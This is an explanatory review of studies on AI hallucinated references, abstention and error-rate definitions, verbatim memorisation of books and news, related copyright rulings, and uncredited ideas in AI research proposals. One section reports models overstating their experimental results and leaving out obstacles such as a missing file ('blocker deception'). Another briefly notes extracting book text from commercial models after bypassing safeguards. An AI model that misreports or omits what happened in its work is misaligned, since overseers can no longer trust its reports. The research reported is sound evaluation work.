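Even with search, the models were more accurate on well-known papers. They got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. They used search for more than 97% of those recent papers, so failing to search was not the main problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 56.9%, while Gemini's fell only from 93.1% to 83.4%, which the researchers took as a sign that Google's search was better. When a model got the author or year wrong, it usually got the journal and identifier wrong too, which suggests that it had copied the record of a different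 paper.

Two of the same researchers had already examined the web addresses that chatbots cite. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether each address worked and, if it did not, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classed dead addresses with no archived copy as hallucinated, and found that these made up 3% to 13% of addresses, depending on the model. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, but some real pages may never have been archived, and counting those as hallucinated would make the estimates too high.

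They also compared ordinary search with "deep research" products, which carry out many searches and write a long report. The hallucination rate was 10.7% for two deep research products and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Most of that difference came from one Gemini product, which cited about 113 web addresses per report and apparently invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's product had a rate of 3.5%. A long list of links was therefore not evidence that the links had been checked. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures may have improved since.

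Search also reduces false statements in long answers. For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI ran three tests that measure the share of false claims in such answers. The highest share was 37.7% in its chart of models without browsing and 5.7% in its chart of models with browsing. Both results came from FActScore, a test in which models write biographies. The charts did not cover exactly the same models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

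Specialised products can be better than general ones at finding real sources. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chatbot except OpenEvidence, a medical tool, returned invented references. Of the relevant papers that only one tool found, PubMed, the free index of medical papers, found more than any chatbot.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. The best-known test of these tools is *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale (2025). They put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 for comparison. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers more than invented cases, which suits these tools because they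 can retrieve a real case and still describe it wrongly.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool in about a third, and GPT-4 in 43%. Another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI but was less useful, because it gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions.

The researchers tested the 2024 versions of the products, which the companies have since changed, so the study is better evidence of the kind of error the tools make than of how often they make it today. For a lawyer using such a tool, invented cases are less of a concern than real cases that the tool misdescribes, which is a reason to read the cases it cites.

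### Three ways to count errors

Tests of short factual questions, which models answer from memory, have the same comparison problem. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it usually abstained. OpenAI's figures imply that when the models did answer, GPT-5-mini was wrong 54% of the time and o4-mini 76% of the time.

Companies and testing organisations use the phrase "hallucination rate" for different fractions. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

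| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 6 | 50 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 26% | 40% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 29% |

Model B looks a little safer on the first percentage and much safer on the last. But for a user who has already received an answer, the share of the model's given answers that are wrong matters most, and Model A does better on that measure. Judging how often a model will be useful also requires the number of right answers.

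The distinction explains an odd result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. The hallucination ranking depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as in the last row of the table. A model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still guess too readily at the rest.

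Newer models do not always abstain more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

How often a model declines to answer matters for references too. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all requests, but it declined 52.1% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, it would answer 479 and invent about 102 references, or 21.3% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher fabrication rate, 13.0%, but hardly ever declined, so a reference from it was more likely to be real. Opus 4.8 is still the better choice for someone who would rather get no reference than a fake one, but its answers need at least as much checking.

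### Questions about people

The most relevant tests for defamation use questions about named people. OpenAI used one called PersonQA, a set of questions with publicly available answers. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, OpenAI calls it "an evaluation that aims to elicit hallucinations". The hallucination rates it produces therefore don't show how often ChatGPT gets facts about people wrong in everyday use.

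In April 2025 PersonQA attracted attention because newer models hallucinated more on it. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 16% of the time. The newer o3 was right 59% of the time but hallucinated 33% of the time, and the smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48% of the time. Techzine reported a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5, released shortly before o3 and o4-mini. According to Techzine, OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall and so gets more right and more wrong, but it did not know why.

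That explanation seems incomplete, because o3 also appears to have been less reliable when it did answer. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 answered 63% of them and got a quarter of those answers wrong, while o3 answered 92% and got more than a third wrong. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether the percentages can be combined in this way, and Willison could find no further details of the test.

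Tracking these results over time has not become easier. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one test, which uses cases that users had flagged. This test may be closer to everyday problems than PersonQA, but its results cannot extend the earlier series. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published in October, lists the same kind of test. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's late-2026 models make fewer false claims about people than its 2025 models.

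Even if PersonQA were well documented, it would measure defamation poorly, because its error count does not separate harmless mistakes from damaging accusations. Using questions with publicly available answers also favours people who have been written about a lot, and models are least likely to guess about them.

### Agents that misreport their own work

Many people now use models as agents, which run searches, write code or carry out experiments and then report what they did. Fabrication in such a report is harder to detect than an invented reference, because readers can't check an agent's actions in a library catalogue.

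In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training language models. It compared the results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could detect this because it had the experiments and a known standard to compare them with, both of which a manager who receives only the write-up lacks.

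Models can also misreport their work by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The decline was narrow, since the same models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces and scored about the same on most alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was less reassured by the similar scores. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and argued that unchanged scores therefore amount to a decline.

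An agent's report can mislead by leaving out an obstacle, even though every sentence in it may be true and the omission is not fabrication in the strict sense. If an agent was supposed to analyse five files but could open only four, a summary that does not mention the unopened file implies an analysis of all five that does not exist. To catch this, someone has to compare the report with the files and the record of what the agent ran.

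### From an error rate to a reference list

Even a low error rate can put invented references in many documents. If a model invents 1% of its references and the errors are independent, a list of 40 has about a 33% chance of containing at least one invented reference (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At the 7.1% rate found for ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic questions, the chance would be about 95%. For 19 out of 20 such lists to contain no invented references, the rate would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one reference in 780.

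Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. In Linardon and colleagues' study, one of the 35 references in the general review of depression was invented, compared with 11 of the 24 in the specialised review of binge eating disorder. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer lists contain invented references, but those lists contain more of them. At a rate of 1%, lists of 40 contain 0.4 invented references on average. If every affected list had four, only 10% of lists would be affected, rather than the 33% expected if errors were independent. A spot check of a few references would then be more likely to expose an affected list.

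The calculation applies to a list that goes straight from the model to the reader. Most published documents have been handled by a person first, and laboratory tests do not measure how that changes the references. A careful author may look up every reference and delete the fakes. Another may ask a chatbot for references only after failing to find any, which is when it is most likely to invent them. Researchers testing models also tend to ask for complete references in a fixed format, often with search switched off, while ordinary users may have search on and ask for something vaguer. The rate of invented references in finished documents could therefore be well below the laboratory rate or, for some careless authors, close to it.

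Laboratory rates also do not measure how many people use the models. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing assistance from a language model. If the rate of invention falls to a third of what it was while ten times as many references come from chatbots, the number of invented references more than triples. Tests that show improvement and complaints about growing damage would then both be correct. To find out how many invented references survive into print, researchers have to count them in published documents, as one audit of 111 million references has done.

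## Tests of how much training text models repeat word for word

Researchers test for word-for-word copying by looking for model output that matches existing text. Their results range from 24 copied passages in 20 million conversations to nearly the whole of a *Harry Potter* novel. Both can be right, because a model that has stored a book repeats much less of it in everyday conversations than a determined researcher can extract.

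### How a model memorises a passage

Most passages in the training text leave only general patterns in a model's weights, such as grammar and common facts. But when a passage appears many times, the small adjustments that training makes to the weights can add up until the model gives almost all the probability to the exact words that follow. The model will then probably continue with the rest of the passage when given its beginning.

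*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that language models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the training text, and when the prompt is longer. The relationships were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these factors added about the same amount to the share of passages a model could reproduce. In the researchers' tests of other families of models, larger models still memorised more, but the effect of repetition was less regular.

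Larger models also memorise text after fewer repetitions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights could reproduce much of a book passage only after processing the passage about 64 times, while models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights needed fewer repetitions. A bigger model trained on the same text will therefore probably memorise more of it, unless the developer removes duplicates or takes other precautions.

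A longer prompt narrows down which passage comes next, without adding to what the model has stored. Many sentences begin "It was a", but a full paragraph from a particular novel has only one published continuation.

Because repetition matters so much, memorisation mostly affects famous text, such as well-known speeches, whereas fabrication mostly affects obscure facts.

### The probability of extraction

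In the standard test of extraction, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (roughly 30 words) and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

Older versions of the test build a single continuation by taking the most probable token at every step, so the result is a yes or no. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), such tests greatly underestimate memorisation. At one point in a passage, a model might give the right word a probability of 45% and a wrong word 50%, but give every other correct word a probability near 100%. The test would always take the wrong word and record a failure, while a chatbot that picks its words with some randomness would reproduce the passage about 45% of the time.

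The alternative is to calculate the probability of the whole passage, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it produces the passage about 0.5% of the time, and it would produce a 100-token passage only about once in 38,000 attempts. Models rarely assign such high probabilities throughout a passage of ordinary text, because even a predictable sentence has places where several words would fit.

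A user can also try more than once. If the model has probability p of producing the passage in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of each token | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
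| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

So a passage that a single user would almost never see may still come out regularly if thousands of people enter the same prompt.

### Memorised books

Researchers need access to the model itself to calculate these probabilities. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore used 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models.

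The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, producing about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted the second half of a window as extracted if the probability of the model generating it was at least 0.1% (the last row of the table above). They calculated how much of the book lay inside at least one extracted passage.

As a check, they ran the procedure on novels published after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Lucky guesses were therefore far too improbable to reach the 0.1% threshold for memorisation.

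The results varied widely. The table below gives the share of two novels that the researchers could extract at different probabilities. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
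| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on text that included Books3, but that does not show whether they memorised any particular book in it. Llama 3.1 70B memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The low average does not weaken a claim by the owner of the rights in *1984*, and the result for *1984* does not support Kadrey's claim.

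Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. The researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of the same size. Developers' training choices evidently affect how much a model memorises, but outsiders can't tell which choices do so because most companies don't publish their training data.

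The figures also depend on prompt length. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

The 43.3% in the first row is the share of *Harry Potter* for which entering the right 50 tokens produces the next 50 exactly at least half the time. It does not mean that the model will print 43% of the novel on request. To reconstruct a book this way, a person would already need half of it as prompts. At the lowest probabilities, they might also need 1,000 attempts for each passage, without knowing which attempt was right.

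However, a model that has memorised a book well enough can reproduce it without all those prompts. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated the whole 304-page book almost exactly. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They say this is an extreme case and does not represent most of the books they tested. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained thousands of words of the same book, nearly word for word, from each commercial model they tested, in some cases after bypassing its safeguards.

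### When a match is not memorisation

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. For example, a user can paste in a paragraph and ask the chatbot to repeat it. If the passage is short, a good model will also sometimes guess the end of a sentence correctly.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much apparent memorisation is just good prediction. It compared passages from a model's training text with similar passages the model could not have seen, such as newer Wikipedia articles. A passage counts as evidence of memorisation only if the model is clearly more likely to produce it than the unseen passages. The test used OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. When it had to produce ten tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages from its training text, but also 1.8% of the unseen ones. About a quarter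 of the apparent memorisation was therefore good prediction, so studies that count very short matches will overstate copying.

Longer passages produce the opposite error. When the researchers applied the same comparison to books, they found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B at probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. The 2025 study's 0.1% threshold was far stricter, so it must have missed a lot of memorised text.

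A model can contain traces of far more text than anyone will ever extract from it. If a passage has a 10⁻²¹ probability of being produced on each attempt, getting it once would take about 30,000 years on average at a billion attempts a second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore want to call a passage extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

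All these probabilities are for exact copies, so a copy with one changed comma fails the test even though a reader would still recognise it. Cooper and colleagues report that passages near the 0.1% threshold often come out almost word for word at the first attempt if the software searches for the most probable continuation instead of choosing words partly at random.

### Copying in response to ordinary requests

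In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked for copying in answers to requests that people might plausibly make, such as one for a travel blog post about Rwanda. Few people ask a model to continue half a page of a novel. The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since these companies do not disclose their training text, the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of text from the public web.

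On average, between about 7% (Google's Gemini models) and just over 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of each answer lay in stretches of at least 50 characters, or about eight to ten words, that appeared word for word in the web text. Rates were similar in about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and older models.

Some of the matches were distinctive, such as "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which only a handful of web pages contained. Others were stock phrases that two people could easily write independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The matches therefore do not mean that 15% of Claude's writing was plagiarised.

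Longer matches are better evidence of copying, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Many of the others were computer code in tutorials, although none of the tasks was specifically about programming.

Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopaedia articles had the most, at over 27%. To test whether conventional style alone explained the overlap, the researchers asked for news articles about events before and after the end of the models' training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation seems to account for a good part of it.

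For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected short stories and explanations that people posted on Reddit, and film reviews from IMDb. In all three groups, the median human text had no 50-character match. The models' median was as high as 7.5% for some kinds of writing. Reddit users probably write less formally than chatbots, which may explain part of the difference.

Film reviews were an exception to the general pattern, with an average overlap for human writers of over 7%, because some reviewers had copied nearly everything. Of 135 reviews that overlapped the web text by at least 80%, 101 repeated older IMDb reviews and 21 repeated text from other websites. Most people copied nothing and a few copied whole reviews, while the models copied a little in many answers. Asking the models to avoid existing text reduced the average overlap but did not eliminate long copied passages.

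These were models from 2024. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with the standard extraction test on more recent open models. On its score for near-exact copying, a value below 0.5 means that a prompt produces less copying than the extraction test. Ordinary sentences scored between 0.017 and 0.201. Extraction tests therefore exaggerate how much copying most users will see.

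However, they do not give an upper limit. When the researchers gave the models no prompt or only a minimal cue, six of the eight scores were at least 0.5, although only one was clearly higher. This may be because the extraction test uses randomly chosen documents, while a model without a prompt can end up producing the text it has memorised best.

### Is copying rare?

In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation, its word for this kind of copying, a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024). The New York Times had by then sued the company and produced examples of ChatGPT repeating articles almost word for word. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the copying.

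According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news articles in the lawsuit and found 24 word-for-word reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates no higher. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also deliberately tried to extract the articles, using over 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public cannot use. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each.

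These figures come from one party to a lawsuit, and the publishers dispute the evidence behind them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the publishers had accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court for sanctions. In March a judge had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order matters because conversations recorded with a filter in place would be poor evidence of how much the model would copy without one.

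The older outputs do not seem to have changed the result much. PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations (presumably the 20 million and the 88 million together), or about 0.00006%. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. If so, few of these users could have plagiarised the articles unknowingly.

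OpenAI's 0.00012% and the 7% to 15% found by Aerni and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI counted conversations that contained a copy from a particular set of articles, and most conversations have nothing to do with those articles. Aerni and colleagues counted characters in any short match with a large part of the web. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot's explanation of black holes, for example, repeats Wikipedia.

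Even a very low rate can produce a steady number of copies. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.00012% would produce about 1,200 copied passages a week from these publishers alone.

The writers' association Authors Guild (2026) has published a brief in which authors suing OpenAI allege that its models reproduce their books to users. Many claimants go further and argue that a model contains the works themselves. According to Cooper and colleagues, one side in these disputes portrays models as giant copy machines, while the other claims that they hold only "statistical correlations". The researchers' results fit neither description. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B can generate a whole novel, which makes it hard to describe as holding only correlations.

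OpenAI is probably right that long copies of news articles are rare in everyday use. Its claim that they appear only when people try to provoke them is weaker, because Aerni and colleagues found occasional long copies without trying to cause any. A model can also have memorised text that it rarely repeats in conversations, because a filter or a refusal can keep that text out of its answers.

### What courts have said about memorised text

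In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court issued the first major ruling that a language model contains copies of its training text. It ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that storing the lyrics in the model counted as copying, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the copies ChatGPT produced. The ruling was open to appeal.

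Cooper and colleagues argue that the case for holding a developer responsible is stronger when a simple prompt produces a copy than when someone, such as a claimant's lawyer, runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to obtain one.

The same Munich court took a similar view of a music generator in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American company Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found Suno's model had memorised the six songs in the case, and that both the stored copies and the outputs infringed copyright. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also holds a recognisable work in altered form. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court prohibited Suno from generating close imitations of the songs without permission. Rath's *Klage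 der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

A model is only partly like a JPEG. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that compression affects the whole picture, whereas a model loses the wording of most of its training text but preserves certain passages very accurately. A court therefore needs evidence about the particular song or book, and cannot infer that a model contains one work because it contains another.

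The High Court in London reached a different conclusion in November 2025. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures. The judge held that a model which does not store or reproduce copyright works is not an "infringing copy" of them, even if its developer used the works in training. Getty had dropped its claim about the program's outputs before the judgment, so the court did not decide whether they infringed copyright. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to reverse the decision at a hearing in November 2026.

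The conflict between the Munich and London rulings seems narrower than the direct contradiction the Freelance describes, because the courts started from different facts. The Munich judges had outputs that closely matched the songs, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. Given the evidence from Cooper and colleagues, one could consistently say that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

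In the United States, the New York Times case has not yet produced a ruling on whether memorised articles infringe copyright. In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed a narrower claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had distributed copies of articles without their copyright information. He regarded the regurgitated passages as "excerpts" of the articles, not copies (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). He was applying one section of a statute on copyright information, so his conclusion does not settle whether a long excerpt infringes copyright.

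Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. For now, the publishers seek a decision on outputs only against Microsoft. PPC Land reports that they consider the same claim against OpenAI premature until the court rules on the request for sanctions. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November and had not yet ruled five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

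Chatbots can also copy text that they have not memorised, by fetching web pages and reproducing them in their answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and is one of the outside parties, argued that ChatGPT probably infringes copyright when it does this, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court believes Google may be held responsible for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A developer could therefore face a claim over pages its chatbot fetches even if its model had memorised no articles.

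## Uncredited ideas and missing attribution

A test that looks for matching words cannot find an idea that a chatbot has reworded. Lee and colleagues' software, for example, missed most of the borrowed ideas in its test set. Suppose a researcher proposes measuring how sure a model is by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers disagree. A chatbot could later suggest "estimating confidence from the spread of repeated outputs". The two descriptions share no phrase, but a specialist would recognise the same method in both.

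A very low similarity score can be a warning sign. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 manuscripts that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals, but their text similarity was abnormally low.

Researchers who study borrowed ideas ask experts to read a chatbot's output and look for earlier work that contains the same ideas. This is slow, so the samples are small.

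### The plagiarised proposals

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 experts compare 50 AI-written research documents with the existing literature. Thirty-six were new proposals, three on each of 12 topics, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with a research agent that Si and colleagues had built in 2024. The agent retrieves related papers, has a language model generate many ideas, removes duplicates and turns some of the rest into proposals. Its prompt includes an instruction not to copy the retrieved papers or build on them. Human judges had earlier rated this agent's proposals as more novel than human ones. The other 14 documents were examples already published by Si and colleagues and by the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

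Twelve of the experts each received five proposals and judged the three closest to their own field, often spending more than an hour on one. Gupta and Pruthi told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each proposal from 1, for a completely novel one, to 5, for one whose method matched an existing paper's part by part. A score of 4 meant that the proposal had borrowed a significant amount from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources whether they agreed, and adjusted the scores.

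The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of the 50). None of the 12 acknowledged its source. Two documents scored 1.

To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately disguised the idea of one known paper. They tried language models with and without a literature search, as well as the scholarly search system OpenScholar and Turnitin, the plagiarism checker many universities use. No method was accurate enough to rely on without being given the source paper. Language models did far better when they received it alongside the proposal. Finding the right paper among millions was difficult because a disguised proposal contains few of the original's words for a search engine to match.

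A clean result from a plagiarism detector is weak evidence of originality. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents share their papers with each other. Its developers ran the abstracts of the agents' best papers through three detectors, which found no plagiarism. When the developers read the papers, they found some new elements but mostly variations on existing algorithms.

Some research agents check their own ideas for novelty. The AI Scientist, described by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, searches a literature index and discards any idea too close to published work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compared ten such checks with human judgement on 45 AI-generated ideas. Annotators considered 28 of the ideas new and 17 already done. The check from the first version of The AI Scientist rejected 11 of the 17 ideas already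 done, but also 11 of the 28 new ones. Si and colleagues' check rejected all 17 of the ideas already done, but also 24 of the new ones. Two other checks rejected nothing.

### The missing comparison with human work

Experts who assume that a source exists will probably find more overlap than experts who don't. One of the study's peer reviewers raised this objection, and added that without human proposals for comparison nobody could say whether the AI rate was unusual. In their reply, Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in a program. Someone who expects bugs will find more of them, and other people can then confirm that the bugs are real. The comparison works well for a part-by-part match but less well for a score of 4, because there is no equivalent of running the program to check whether an idea was borrowed. The people who confirmed the borrowing had also written the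 supposed sources, and they may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's.

The reply also disclosed that Gupta had rated ten of the 14 published examples during early exploratory work and had given six of them a score of at least 4. If all six survived the check with the source authors, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate for the other 40 documents is 15%. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

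In place of a control group, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of plagiarism. The share of papers with a complaint equivalent to a score of 4 or 5 was about 3% overall, and ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% by conference. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had told those reviewers to look for a source. Gupta and Pruthi argue that experts overlook borrowed ideas unless they are looking for them, and if that is right, the 3% is too low.

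The team behind The AI Scientist responded that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make too. The old peer reviews cannot confirm or refute this. Lu and colleagues do list reusing other people's ideas without proper credit among the risks of automated research in their 2026 paper.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* comes closest to a replication, with a hand audit of 45 ideas drawn from 400 that later research realised. Annotators compared each idea with 20 abstracts and decided whether any one paper did substantially the same thing. After weighting the sample to represent all 400 ideas, the researchers estimated that 60% were novel and that someone had already carried out about 40%. So a high rate of overlap does not seem to depend on telling experts to presume plagiarism. But only one annotator judged each idea, and an agent can reinvent a method without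 copying it.

Two other studies compare AI and human work, though they measure closeness to earlier research, not missing credit. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers that cited at least one of the papers the agents had started from. The AI ideas were closer to those starting papers, with an average distance of 0.322 against 0.410 for the human papers, and this held in all 12 scientific fields. A manual check in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 17 of 20 AI ideas combined elements of their reference papers, while the corresponding human ideas did not. When GPT-6 Astra applied the same test to all the AI ideas, the share was 78.4%.

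Human papers also resemble each other. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in four research fields, using papers published in 2026. It broke each idea into elements, such as its problem and its proposed approach, and gave rarer kinds of match more weight. Depending on the field, 11% to 14% of a paper's idea, by weight, also appeared in another paper. Some of that is surely coincidence, which is a reason not to treat every resemblance in an AI proposal as theft.

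It therefore remains unclear whether AI proposals borrow without credit more often than human ones. A fair test would give the same experts an unlabelled mixture of both and ask them to search for sources, without hinting at what they might find. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) contains a suitable review form, which encourages reviewers to search for related work before choosing one of six grades of novelty, from "essentially identical to many existing papers" to "highly original".

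### How AI search tools credit journalism

When a chatbot answers from web pages, crediting them should be much easier than tracing an idea back to the training text. Two large tests in 2025 found that chatbots often failed to credit the pages correctly.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published the first test in the Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

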